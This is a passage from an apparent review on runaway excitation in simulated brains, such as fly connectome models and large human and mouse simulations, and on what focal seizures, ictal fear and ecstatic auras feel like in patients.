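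The problem occurred in the model's olfactory system. Receptor neurons respond to an odour and excite projection neurons in the antennal lobe. These excite the Kenyon cells, about 4,500 neurons in the mushroom body, a structure that flies need to learn about odours. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, and different odours activate different sets. In the model, an odour activated 68% of them. When two odours shared no receptor type, nine in ten of the most active 5% of cells were still the same for both.

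Most of these cells were not responding to the odour at all. Minnick and colleagues varied the input to the receptor neurons and counted the Kenyon cells that fired, both in the original network and in a repaired version:

| Input to the receptor neurons | Kenyon cells firing, original | Kenyon cells firing, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None, after an earlier burst of input | 67% | 4.2% |
| 5 spikes per second | 68% | 8.2% |
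| 120 spikes per second | 77% | 68% |

When the original network started silent and received no input, no Kenyon cells fired. Input at 5 spikes per second was enough to start the activity, and 67% of the cells kept firing after the input ended. This is the bistability described in the previous section, in a circuit copied from an animal rather than designed to be bistable.

Minnick and colleagues traced the activity to a loop in the antennal lobe between projection neurons and local neurons, whose branches stay inside the lobe. Of the 429 local neurons, 105 are predicted to release acetylcholine, which excites other neurons in the fly. Projection neurons excite these 105 local neurons, which excite the projection neurons in return. A typical local neuron of this kind has 3,029 output synapses, compared with 456 for one that releases the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

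In a living fly, the same cells do not cause runaway activity. They excite projection neurons largely through electrical synapses, with some chemical transmission, and inhibition between different parts of the lobe is stronger than excitation. The model has no electrical synapses and gives every chemical synapse of these cells its full excitatory strength, which was enough to make the loop sustain itself.

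Silencing the cells confirmed that they caused the runaway activity. When Minnick and colleagues silenced a single type, with 34 cells, the share of Kenyon cells that fired fell from 68% to 50%. When they silenced all 105 cells, about 0.06% of the network, it fell to 2%.

For the repair, they kept the cells and weakened their output synapses. An odour activated 43% of the Kenyon cells when the synapses were at half strength, 15% at a quarter, and 6.1% at 0.15 of full strength, which is within the range for a living fly. They had decided beforehand to use the largest factor that brought the share to between 3 and 15% and kept the responses to two odours reasonably distinct. The figure of 0.15 was therefore chosen to make the Kenyon cells behave as they had in earlier experiments, and is not a measurement of how strong these synapses are. Even after the repair, driving every receptor neuron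 hard activated 68% of the Kenyon cells.

An incorrect transmitter prediction accounted for a smaller part of the excess activity. The fly has one APL neuron on each side of its brain, which normally releases GABA onto the Kenyon cells and keeps most of them quiet. The software that predicts transmitters from electron microscope images labelled both APL neurons as releasing acetylcholine, so in the model they excite the cells they should inhibit. Correcting their sign lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%. Correcting every neuron whose transmitter researchers have verified gave the same 42%. Most of the excess remained, and only weakening the loop removed it. Minnick and colleagues left the wrong sign in place for their main experiments because they were testing the connectome as it stands. The repaired network still contains the error, and some of the reduction to 0.15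 may be compensating for it.

Minnick and colleagues describe this activity as a "dense, self-sustaining code" and do not call any of it a seizure. It fits the idea of runaway excitation because it sustains itself and the circuit's inhibition does not end it. They did not report a measure of synchrony, so it is unknown whether the neurons also fired in step. The activity did not take over the whole nervous system. During one run in a simulated body, neurons in the mushroom body averaged about 39 spikes per second, while those that drive the front legs averaged fewer than three.

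### Normal behaviour with an abnormal circuit

Even with its smell circuit stuck on, the simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. Anyone judging the emulation by its behaviour there would have concluded that it was working.

The reason is how Minnick and colleagues connected the network to the body. A fixed, hand-written rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and sets which way it turns. The mushroom body only determines how attractive the odour is, through the balance between output neurons that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. A circuit that always favours approach is therefore good enough. When they replaced the disabled mushroom body's output with a constant number, the fly went from reaching none of the sources in a test arena to reaching all of them again.

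The fault became apparent when Minnick and colleagues simulated learning. They let certain Kenyon-cell synapses weaken whenever a signal representing punishment arrived, which should teach the fly to avoid an odour only if the odour and the signal come together. In the original network, the signal alone had nearly the same effect, because the Kenyon cells were firing even without an odour. None of the 20 flies that received the signal alone went to the odour afterwards. In the repaired network, all 20 flies that received the signal alone still went to the odour, and none of the 20 that received both did.

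A runaway circuit can ruin one ability while leaving another intact. It can also give the emulation a lasting aversion to something it never encountered during training. To be confident of finding such a circuit, researchers would have to examine the emulation's neurons or test a wide range of its abilities.

### Runs that stayed quiet

The same neuron model and constants do not always lead to runaway activity. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 10 spikes per second, only 45 of the 127,400 neurons in their simulation became active. At 200 spikes per second, 455 did. The activity spread along the feeding circuit but no further.

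This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Every neuron in that model starts out silent, and the smell circuit in the larger network was also silent until something drove it. A test of feeding is little evidence that a loop elsewhere in the brain is stable. Shiu and colleagues also partly tuned the model by choosing the strength of its synapses so that sugar would activate a motor neuron that moves the fly's mouthparts. A much higher value might have made the network unstable, but they had no reason to choose one.

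In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran the same fly model on Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed for spiking networks. For a speed test in which every neuron was meant to fire at a steady background rate, they made the synapses so weak that incoming spikes had almost no effect, partly "to prevent potential runaway excitation". They did not report running the test with synapses at normal strength, so we can conclude only that they considered runaway a real possibility.

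Minnick and colleagues tried something similar with normal synapses in their own network. They gave every neuron random input at 2 to 10 spikes per second, then stimulated neurons that detect an approaching object. In a fly, these neurons trigger an escape through a large cell called the giant fibre. Stimulating them still raised the giant fibre's rate, by 24.5 spikes per second with the weakest background input and by 5.2 with the strongest. The rate could hardly have risen that much if the whole network had already been close to its maximum. Moderate background activity therefore does not seem to send all of this connectome into runaway. With input at 20 spikes per second, however, only one of the pathways they tested still worked.

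In the speed test on Loihi 2, a second of simulated time took 0.19 seconds to compute when the neurons fired at 0.5 spikes per second, but 5.8 seconds when they fired at 40, because the chip does work mainly when neurons spike. Runaway excitation would therefore slow a simulation severely on hardware like this. If it involved enough of the network, an operator might notice it from the longer run time, without recording any neurons.

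### Epilepsy as an experimental condition

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest simulation with a deliberate epilepsy condition. The simulation had 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, about as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses, and it ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The paper presents one network as epileptic and another as normal.

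The human data behind it are much coarser than the fly data. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and set the number of neurons in each from its volume of grey matter, measured by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They estimated the odds that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another from diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by following the movement of water. They drew the rest at random, including the strength and delay of each synapse. The program can recreate a synapse from a random-number seed whenever a spike has to cross it, instead of storing it. The model has a human brain's size and roughly its long-distance layout, but not the cell-by-cell wiring of any person.

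Feng and colleagues do not say what they changed to make the epileptic network, so nobody could repeat the comparison between the two networks from their description or say which change mattered. They cite a general overview of seizures and epilepsy and describe the resulting activity as consistent with impaired transmission at synapses, but this is their interpretation of the firing pattern.

Their evidence for a difference is a pair of plots showing when individual neurons fired. The plots cover 5,638 neurons, about one in every 15 million, from four blocks of the cortical area that handles touch. In the epileptic network, excitatory neurons in some layers fired in irregular clusters, and their activity rose and fell noticeably. The inhibitory neurons fired steadily and followed these changes less closely. In the normal network, both kinds fired evenly.

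Clustered firing is a step towards hypersynchrony, but the plots do not prove that the network had a seizure. Feng and colleagues give no firing rates or measure of synchrony for the two networks, and they do not show a seizure beginning, spreading or stopping. They also say they designed the system to reproduce resting activity in both conditions, so the plot may represent an epileptic brain between seizures.

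It would be hard to tell what a seizure did to this model in any case, because the model does so little when it runs normally. A seizure in a person interrupts speech, movement or memory, and the model has none of these. It has no senses or body, its synapses never change, and Feng and colleagues did not test it on any task. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that functional MRI records from living brains.

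A simulation of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has fewer neurons but models each one in far more detail. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, led the project with Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications and announced it in November 2025. The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one compartment, but Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron in this simulation has hundreds of interacting compartments.

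The Allen Institute proposes using the model to study epilepsy, among other things. It suggests that researchers could watch how seizures spread through the cortex and test treatments without risk to an animal. But the run it released shows the cortex at rest, so this is still a plan.

Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, so a one-minute seizure could take about half an hour to compute. That would give a person or an automatic monitor time to notice the seizure and stop the run before most of the seizure had been simulated. A simulation that ran faster than real time would not allow this.

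### Models of particular patients

The most developed seizure simulations have a medical purpose. When drugs fail to control a person's epilepsy, surgeons may remove the tissue where the seizures start. To help surgeons find that tissue, Huifang Wang, Viktor Jirsa and colleagues at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a computer model of an individual patient's brain.

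The review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes how a simulation of a patient's brain can help locate the source of seizures. MRI scans show the patient's brain regions and the connections between them. A small set of equations, called the Epileptor, models each region and can switch between normal activity and a seizure. A statistical method then adjusts the model until it reproduces seizures that doctors recorded through electrodes inside the patient's brain. The regions that must be highly excitable for the model to match these recordings are the likely source of the seizures.

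In *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy*, for example, the patient was a 23-year-old woman whose seizures came from the left occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The researchers started by assuming that all her brain regions were healthy. They fitted the model to three of her spontaneous seizures separately and then pooled the estimates.

Wang, Jirsa and colleagues tested the method on past records of 53 patients. Its precision was 0.6, so doctors had also identified about six in ten of the regions it picked out as a source. The physical distance between the two sets of regions was small. But doctors can misjudge the source, so a disagreement does not show whether they or the method was wrong. To get around this problem, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, used data from 30 real patients to create 30 virtual ones, whose seizure sources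 are known because the researchers put them there. The review *Multimodal artificial intelligence in epilepsy* reports that the Virtual Epileptic Patient has since entered several prospective clinical trials but still needs a great deal of computing power and high-quality data.

These models reproduce human seizures better than any of the spiking networks do, but they contain no individual neurons. Each region is a neural-mass model, which describes a large population of cells with a few collective variables. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, explain that such reductions make a model much easier to fit to one person but lose detail about individual cells. They also warn that a match with large-scale recordings does not identify a single underlying cause. A seizure in such a model doesn't show whether real wiring tends towards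 runaway activity, because the modellers wrote the ability to have seizures into every region.

### How often an untuned emulation would be unstable

The cases of accidental runaway activity are too few to give a rate, and they all come from one species. The quiet runs are also not independent of the unstable ones, because Shiu, Wang and Minnick and their colleagues all used the same neuron equations and nearly the same constants. In effect, there are only two kinds of fly model, and both produced activity that sustained itself when it should not have. Given this record, a modeller who runs a newly mapped brain without adjustments should expect some part of it to be unstable, and should treat a quiet first run as a sign that the test was too narrow.

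Published models probably make runaway activity look rarer than it is, because modellers usually correct a network that fires out of control before they describe it. Huang and colleagues list tuning as a normal stage of their work, needed to make a raw model stable. The fly model by Minnick and colleagues is unusual because they left the faults in on purpose and measured them.

In Minnick and colleagues' model, the real wiring caused the runaway activity. When they shuffled the connectome, keeping the number, size and sign of each neuron's connections, the share of active neurons in the mushroom body fell from 77% to 2%. The 2019 comparison with a shuffled network had suggested the opposite, that real wiring has some built-in protection against runaway activity. The two results do not contradict each other outright, because the teams shuffled in different ways and asked different questions.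 But they do rule out any simple claim that a faithful copy of the wiring will be stable.

Better data should lower the risk. Both fly models went wrong where the modellers lacked information about synapses, such as which transmitter a cell releases or whether a connection is electrical. But a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as a fly's, and in Minnick and colleagues' model, 105 misread cells were enough to fill a large part of one structure with false activity. Nobody has shown how the number of such loops grows with brain size, or whether the richer inhibition of a mammal's cortex would contain them.

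The repair was possible because Minnick and colleagues knew that 68% was too high. Other scientists had recorded from the Kenyon cells of living flies and found 5 to 10%. No one has a comparable figure for most circuits in the human brain. Somebody emulating a particular person would need recordings from that person's living brain to know which parts of the emulation were too active.

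## What focal seizures feel like: auras and ictal fear

Unlike a simulated fly with an overactive smell circuit, people with focal epilepsy can often describe what their seizures feel like. They can do this because the discharge may disturb one part of the brain while the rest can still notice and remember what is happening. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of what abnormal firing feels like.

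### The range of auras

Cao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value*, studied 146 people who had surgery for drug-resistant focal epilepsy, of whom 94 reported auras. According to Picard, an aura usually lasts from a few seconds to half a minute, and always less than two or three minutes.

Many auras start as an odd sensation in the stomach that rises towards the chest. People may also experience déjà vu, imagined smells, sudden emotions, or distortions such as voices that sound slow or far away. Many of these experiences involve the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. Its inner part contains the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, and the amygdala, a small cluster of cells that scientists have long associated with fear. *Correlation Between Ictal Signs and Anatomical Subgroups in Temporal Lobe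 Seizures*, which analyses recordings from electrodes inside the brain, links fear, rising stomach sensations and automatisms (repetitive movements such as chewing or fumbling) to this inner part and to the front tip of the lobe.

A patient's aura is usually the same each time because the discharge tends to start in the same place and spread along the same connections. *Ictal Affect*, a 1958 study of emotion in seizures, reports that a patient's emotion keeps the same quality and comes at the same point in each attack. *Ictal Fear in Children* (Ugalde-Canitrot, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes seven children whose fear kept the same form throughout their history of seizures.

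The aura does not always show where the seizure began. Picard points out that a discharge can start in a region where it causes no symptoms, so the person notices nothing until it spreads to a region where it does. The symptoms can also change. Biran, Admon and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction of Temporal Lobe Epilepsy and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, describe a woman whose seizures changed about six months after a sexual assault. She screamed, hid under her blanket and said "take him away from me", none of which had happened in her earlier seizures. They suggest that the trauma changed the route by which her seizures spread. If so, the same initial fault might feel different to two people because of their past experiences.

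### What 100 patients remembered

Greyson, Fountain and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures*, interviewed 100 patients at an epilepsy clinic in Virginia. Of these, 55 could recall some experience connected with their seizures, mostly brief fragments of sensation and not a coherent story. All 55 described distorted or false perceptions, and 44 described emotions:

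| Kind of experience | Patients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted or false perceptions | 55 | Flashing lights, music, a smell of sulphur |
| Emotions | 44 | Fear, sadness, a feeling of being pursued; less often euphoria |
| Changes in thinking | 40 | Déjà vu, racing thoughts, a single word repeating |
| Other changes in consciousness | 32 | Feeling dazed, drunk or as if falling into darkness |
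| Other bodily sensations | 31 | Nausea, palpitations, pounding in the head |
| Tingling and similar sensations | 23 | Electric jolts, numbness in the face, dizziness |

Some of these emotions may not have come from the discharge itself. When Greyson and colleagues asked about timing, 39 of the 55 patients said their experiences happened during the aura, 30 during the seizure and 25 just after it. Many gave more than one answer and some could not tell, so the researchers could not separate the three periods. Fear during an aura may come directly from the discharge, but fear after a seizure may be an ordinary reaction to waking up confused on the floor.

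A seizure can also cause fear indirectly, when the person is still able to worry about another symptom. About once a month, a 28-year-old woman had a seizure in which she could think of words but could not say them. During these seizures she seemed to float above her body and watch it, while still feeling sensations from it. She was afraid that something might happen to her body while she was not in control of it. If someone brushed against her, the touch would bring her back and end the seizure.

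Patients' answers also depended on how they were asked. No patient mentioned leaving their body when asked for an open description, but seven reported it when a questionnaire raised the subject. Some had forgotten the sensation, and others had not thought the interviewer meant that kind of thing. Only one of the seven found the experience pleasant.

The 55% is not a reliable estimate for everyone with epilepsy, because Greyson and colleagues did not interview every patient who came to the clinic and excluded people whose intellectual impairment or psychotic symptoms would have made their answers unreliable. The figure also covers each patient's whole history, so the 55 patients include 29 who remembered more than ten such experiences and three who remembered only one.

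### Seizures that begin with bliss

Ecstatic seizures are strong evidence against the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's belief that neither a local discharge nor an electric current could awaken joy or pleasure. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* quotes this remark by Penfield, who mapped the brain by stimulating it in awake patients. Ecstatic seizures are rare, and a review that Picard co-wrote in 2016 found 52 cases in the medical literature. The real number is probably higher, because patients struggle to describe the experience and worry that others will think they are mentally ill.

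All of Picard's patients felt physical well-being, which some described as warmth rising from the feet or as being covered in velvet. They felt more aware of themselves, and time seemed to stretch into an "eternal now". Some no longer felt a boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Detailed interviews suggested that a feeling of certainty comes first, in which everything seems clear and self-evident, and that bliss follows from it. Picard had initially taken intense joy to be the core of the experience. The effects can outlast the seizure. One patient no longer feared death, and an atheist physicist became a Christian.

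Ecstatic auras probably arise in the insula, an area of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes that receives signals about the state of the body. In one patient with electrodes inside the brain, the ecstatic feeling occurred as the seizure discharge reached the upper front part of the insula. Doctors reproduced ecstatic auras by stimulating this area in at least six patients who had ecstatic seizures, and induced an ecstatic aura in a patient who had never had one. In many other people, stimulating this area causes no ecstasy.

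In Picard's tentative explanation, the brain continually predicts the state of the body, and the front of the insula compares these predictions with incoming signals. A mismatch produces a prediction error. If the seizure stopped the insula from generating these errors, the body would seem perfectly predicted, and the person would feel no uncertainty. Picard also suggests that the discharge might instead block the processing of surprise more generally. On either account, excess firing creates a feeling by blocking a normal function rather than simply increasing a pleasure signal.

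A seizure in nearly the same place can be terrifying. One girl in Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues' study had a patch of malformed cortex in the right upper front insula and the adjoining frontal lobe. Her seizures there made her see a stranger threatening and chasing her, and electrical stimulation of the same area also produced fear. Electrodes a few millimetres apart may reach different cells, so this doesn't prove that the same neurons can produce both terror and bliss. But excess activity can evidently be pleasant or unpleasant, and a recording that locates it at the front of the insula isn't enough to tell whether the person feels terror or bliss.

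Unpleasant auras seem to be more common than pleasant ones. In *Ictal Affect*, fear or anxiety was the most frequent emotion, and vague unpleasant sensations were also common. Only a minority of patients reported pleasure. Reluctance to talk about ecstatic seizures may explain some of this imbalance, but nobody knows how much.

### How often seizures cause fear

Ictal fear comes from the seizure discharge, not from the thought of having a seizure. Cao and colleagues counted a fear aura only when the patient felt sudden fear at the start of a seizure, without any context and without dreading the seizure itself. By this definition, 31 of their 146 patients (21%) had fear auras in at least some of their seizures.

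In other cohorts they cite, rates of ictal fear range from 7% to 36%, largely because the researchers selected different patients. The lowest rate is in people with focal epilepsy of unknown cause, and the highest is in people with scarring in the inner temporal lobe, where fear is especially likely to arise. *Ictal Fear or Panic Attack, This Is the Question* (Castellana, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 10 to 15% for temporal lobe epilepsy in general.

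The strictest count is far lower. Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues searched the records of 1,624 children admitted to a Madrid hospital for long-term monitoring by video and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. They required at least two recorded seizures in which fear appeared within seconds, was the main symptom and took the same form each time. The child also had to stay conscious for most of the seizure. Only seven children (0.43%) qualified. This method misses children who had no seizure while in hospital, but looser methods can count too many. Of the 12 children the search first identified, four turned out not to have epileptic episodes: two were waking up incompletely, one had vertigo and one had psychogenic seizures, which resemble epilepsy but have a psychological origin.

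All these figures count patients rather than seizures or minutes of fear, so a person with one frightening aura a year counts the same as a child with several terrifying seizures a day.

### What frightened patients see and do

The seven children had 130 recorded seizures, which lasted between two seconds and three minutes. Six had frightening hallucinations or illusions. One girl saw a stranger attack and kill her whole family. A boy saw something like a monster in his surroundings, for example in a curtain, and then realized it was not one. For another girl, real sounds blended into a creepy noise. The children gave detailed accounts and usually described the experience as at least as vivid as their memories of real events.

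The patients screamed, called for their mothers and clung to relatives. More than half covered their faces with their hands. Heart rate rose by at least 25% in every seizure long enough to measure it. Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues could not tell whether the seizure discharge raised the heart rate directly, because intense emotion and sudden waking would also have raised it.

Some patients feel fear without seeing anything to be afraid of. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Occipital Lobe Epilepsy With Ictal Fear*, describe a ten-year-old boy who screamed for his mother and told her to find the doctor. Afterwards he remembered being afraid, but not of any particular object or scene, and he had seen nothing unusual.

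Ictal fear can look so much like a panic attack that doctors confuse the two. Castellana and colleagues list several differences:

| | Ictal fear | Panic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Half a minute to two minutes | Five to ten minutes |
| Alertness | May be lost | Preserved |
| Hallucinations, déjà vu or amnesia | More than 5% of cases | Very rare |
| Automatisms | Common | Infrequent |
| Dread of the next attack | Uncommon | Very frequent |
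| Agoraphobia | Absent | Present |

None of these signs is decisive alone. Both conditions can cause a racing heart and breathlessness, and people with epilepsy have panic attacks about six times as often as other people.

Castellana and colleagues' own patient, a 25-year-old woman, had been treated for panic attacks for 15 years. Her episodes of fear, palpitations and nausea had begun when she was eight and usually lasted about a minute. The antidepressant citalopram did not help. During video-EEG monitoring she had five seizures, all with intense fear. In one, she saw people in the room watching her and telling her to breathe. She chewed and brought her right hand to her mouth, but she could talk, and during two of the seizures she phoned her parents for help. The EEG showed abnormal rhythms over the right temporal lobe, and a brain scan showed a possible malformation in the right amygdala.

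### Where ictal fear arises

If seizures stop after a surgeon removes some brain tissue, that tissue was probably needed to produce them. In Cao and colleagues' cohort, 110 of the 146 patients became free of disabling seizures, including 24 who had previously had fear auras. Those 24 patients' seizures had come from the temporal lobe in 15 cases, the frontal lobe in seven and the junction between two lobes in two.

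The raw counts understate how common fear auras were in frontal lobe epilepsy. Half of the 14 successfully treated patients with frontal lobe epilepsy had them, compared with 22% of the 69 with temporal lobe epilepsy, although this difference could be due to chance. No patients with parietal, occipital or insular epilepsy had a fear aura, but there were only 15 such patients.

Cao and colleagues found no clear difference in how often fear auras occurred in patients with seizures from the left side of the brain (19%) and the right (24%). Wang and colleagues cite a review of 144 published cases in which 68% had a focus on the right. Published cases are not a representative sample, so Cao's surgical cohort is better evidence, although it is too small to rule out a modest difference.

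To find which tissue produces ictal fear, researchers compare the timing of the fear with recordings from inside the brain, because surgery shows only which tissue a seizure needs. Biraben, Taussig and colleagues (2001), in *Fear as the main feature of epileptic seizures*, studied eight patients, four of whom had electrodes deep in the brain. They concluded that intense ictal fear involves a network made up of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes; the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe; and the temporal part of the limbic system, a group of structures important for emotion that includes the amygdala. They left open whether the seizure discharge activates this network or interferes with it.

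Other work also implicates the cingulate cortex. *Superior Frontal Sulcus Focal Cortical Dysplasia Type II* examines seizures from a malformation higher in the frontal lobe. In one group of patients, the seizures combined fear, vigorous movement and pouting, and involved networks that included the middle and anterior cingulate. The paper also cites evidence that stimulating the middle cingulate can produce agitated, fearful behaviour.

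Wang and colleagues studied a boy whose seizures began near the back of the brain. In a representative seizure, abnormal activity started in the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision. He showed fear one second later, before the discharge reached his amygdala. One passage in the paper says it got there 12 seconds after the seizure began, and another says 17. The paper is also inconsistent about the side of the brain. The recordings indicate the left, but parts of the surgical account refer to the right. He had no seizures in the year after surgery, which supports an origin near the back of the brain.

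One case cannot completely rule out a role for the amygdala. The electrodes sampled only a few places, and cells can change their firing without joining the seizure discharge. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier patient whose seizures also began in the occipital lobe, but whose fear depended on the discharge spreading to the amygdala. However, Castellana and colleagues cite two people whose sudden panic came from parietal seizures that did not spread to the inner temporal lobe.

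*Human amygdala stimulation effects on emotion physiology and emotional experience* (Inman, Bijanki and colleagues, 2020) describes electrical stimulation of the amygdala in nine epilepsy patients who did not know when the current was on. Stronger currents increased the patients' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and generally slowed their hearts. Only one patient reported fear and anxiety, and that patient's heart sped up. The team noted in Emory Health Sciences, a university blog, that patients may not have reported subtle or passing feelings. Terror would have been hard to overlook, so the current evidently did not cause it in the other eight.

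*Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions* reports that stimulating the amygdala on either side can produce pleasant as well as unpleasant emotions. Some people can panic without a working amygdala. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes an experiment in which three people with damage to both amygdalas all had panic attacks after inhaling carbon dioxide. The researchers suggested that the amygdala may sometimes restrain fear.

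In *Electrical stimulation studies of emotion*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concludes from more than 60 years of experiments that stimulating one brain region does not guarantee a particular emotion. The effects vary between people, and many are not emotional. Stimulating areas not usually considered emotional can also produce emotions.

Unlike a brief local current, a seizure can recruit many regions in turn. Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues found that stimulating the amygdala alone did not evoke fear. In one girl, stimulating the lower part of the insula did, either alone or together with the amygdala and hippocampus. They propose that a seizure can start in any of several connected places but causes fear only after it has rapidly disturbed a widespread fear network. This would explain why seizures that start in different lobes can cause the same emotion. It would also mean that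 high firing rates cause fear only if the right set of regions takes part.

### Whether fearful behaviour and felt fear can come apart

Felt fear and fearful behaviour occurred together in the children studied by Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues, but the selection criteria made this almost inevitable. The researchers searched the records for the words "fear", "fright" or "panic", and included only children who remained conscious for most of the seizure. Biraben and colleagues likewise excluded patients who had lost consciousness. Such studies describe conscious fear well, but they are poorly suited to finding fearful behaviour without it.

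Bodily signs of emotion can occur without reported fear. Eight of the nine patients in Inman and colleagues' experiment reported no fear when the current changed their skin conductance or heart rate. But these changes are small, automatic responses, much simpler than screaming or hiding.

It is harder to establish that a seizure can cause frightened behaviour without the feeling of fear. Ugalde-Canitrot and colleagues note that earlier research tended to associate the conscious feeling with the temporal lobe and the behaviour with the frontal lobe or with both lobes together. That division suggests that a seizure might cause the behaviour alone. The report that middle cingulate stimulation produces fearful behaviour is consistent with this, but the behaviour doesn't show whether the person felt afraid.

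In Biran and colleagues' study, EEG confirmed that the woman's new attacks were epileptic. In one recorded seizure she called for her mother and sister, looked frightened and screamed "Why", and about half a minute later she partly followed commands. She remembered none of her attacks. The discharge may have replayed frightened movements and words while she felt nothing, or she may have been terrified and then forgotten it. *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* (Saouda, Kassem-Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who pleaded to be held so that he would not die and also remembered nothing.

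A patient can also feel fear during an aura with little or no outward sign, so an observer could miss real terror. Wang and colleagues interpret their case using a theory that separates the brain circuits behind automatic responses to threat from those that support the conscious feeling of fear. If the theory is right, amygdala activity could be a poor guide to whether a patient is suffering.

### When inhibition weakens throughout the brain

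A focal seizure starts with a fault in one area, whereas a modeller who makes every inhibitory synapse too weak creates a fault everywhere. The closest human parallel is a drug that weakens inhibition throughout the brain, such as the beta-carboline FG 7142. It acts on the same site of the GABA receptor as benzodiazepine sedatives such as diazepam, but with the opposite effect. According to *β-Carboline (FG-7142) modulates fear but not anxiety-like behaviour in zebrafish*, it reduces transmission by GABA and so raises activity in the affected circuits.

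In 1983, Dorow and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that FG 7142 caused severe anxiety in people. Lader and Bruce (1986), in *States of anxiety and their induction by drugs*, wrote that human experience with beta-carbolines was limited but that the drugs had produced panic states. According to *The Oscillatory Profile Induced by the Anxiogenic Drug FG-7142*, scientists stopped giving FG 7142 to people because of these severe reactions. The human evidence is therefore limited and unlikely to grow.

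Venault and Chapouthier (2007), in *From the Behavioral Pharmacology of Beta-Carbolines to Seizures, Anxiety, and Memory*, report that several beta-carbolines improve learning at low doses, cause anxiety at moderate ones and trigger convulsions at high ones. Raising the dose resembles gradually weakening inhibition in a network. If an emulation responded in the same way, slightly weak inhibition might make it anxious well before its activity ran away, and a monitor that detected only seizures would miss that anxiety.

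Most support for that sequence comes from animals, whose anxiety researchers have to infer from behaviour. *Pharmacological modulation of conditioned fear in the fear-potentiated startle test* lists FG 7142 and pentylenetetrazol, a drug that causes convulsions, among the compounds that have proved useful for studying anxiety-like behaviour. In other experiments, animals learn to recognize the state that pentylenetetrazol produces, which researchers use as a stand-in for anxiety. But the animals might be detecting changes that come before a convulsion rather than fear. The animal results also don't all agree. Venault and Chapouthier found that mice bred for high or low sensitivity to a convulsive beta-carboline also differed in anxiety, but not always in the expected direction.

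The drug also differs from a global error in a simulation. *Pharmacology of the beta-carboline FG-7,142, a partial inverse agonist* (2007) explains that FG 7142 binds most strongly to one subtype of GABA receptor, so it does not weaken all inhibition equally. The drug also affects dopamine, serotonin and other chemical systems, and makes the heart and stress hormones more reactive. Some of the volunteers' panic may have come from feeling their hearts race. An emulation without a simulated body would lack that feedback, and nobody has tested how much of the fear would remain.

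## How seizures take consciousness away

A focal seizure may consist only of an aura. Often, though, the person soon stops answering, stares or fumbles with a sleeve, and later remembers little. Even then, the discharge may occupy only part of one temporal lobe, which neurologists do not usually regard as essential for consciousness. The discharge must therefore also be affecting other parts of the brain.

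Cavanna and Ali argue that different types of seizure impair consciousness by disturbing the same set of brain structures. This set overlaps with the default mode network, a group of regions most active when a person is not busy with an outside task. But each type disturbs these structures differently. An absence seizure locks the cortex into a rhythm with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. A temporal lobe seizure can shut down the systems that keep the cortex awake. A tonic-clonic seizure drives much of the cortex directly.

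In most of these studies, "loss of consciousness" means loss of responsiveness, and in animals there is little else to measure.

### Absence seizures make the cortex quieter

During an absence seizure, an EEG shows a sharp peak followed by a slow wave, repeating three or four times a second in people and seven to nine times a second in rats. Neurologists call the peaks spikes, but each one sums the activity of many cells. McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, found that neurons fire less than usual during these seizures, even though such large peaks suggest intense firing.

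McCafferty and colleagues studied rats bred to have absence seizures, and used no drugs while recording. Earlier animal studies had often used anaesthetics, which can make neurons abnormally excitable. Testing behaviour had also been difficult, because a demanding task keeps a rat so alert that its seizures stop. The researchers trained 14 rats to lick a spout for sugar water after a tone, then made the tone quiet and infrequent enough for seizures to continue. The rats responded to 88% of tones between seizures, 0.4% during them and 78% just afterwards. In an easier task, where the rats could lick whenever they liked for occasional rewards, some licking continued in about 5% of seizures. Those seizures were shorter and had a weaker electrical rhythm.

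In the part of the cortex that handles touch, the average firing rate fell from 4.5 to 3.5 spikes per second during a seizure. In the part of the thalamus that supplies it, the rate fell from 13.2 to 9.1. The change in a neuron's rate, $\Delta S$, depends on what happens in each cycle of the rhythm:

$$\Delta S = (PS - TD) \times F$$

Here $PS$ is the number of extra spikes the neuron fires around the EEG peak, $TD$ is the number it misses during the slow wave, and $F$ is the number of cycles per second. On average, the neurons missed more spikes during the wave than they gained around the peak. But at about seven cycles a second, the average cortical neuron lost only one spike every seven cycles. Such a small loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation for an almost total failure to respond.

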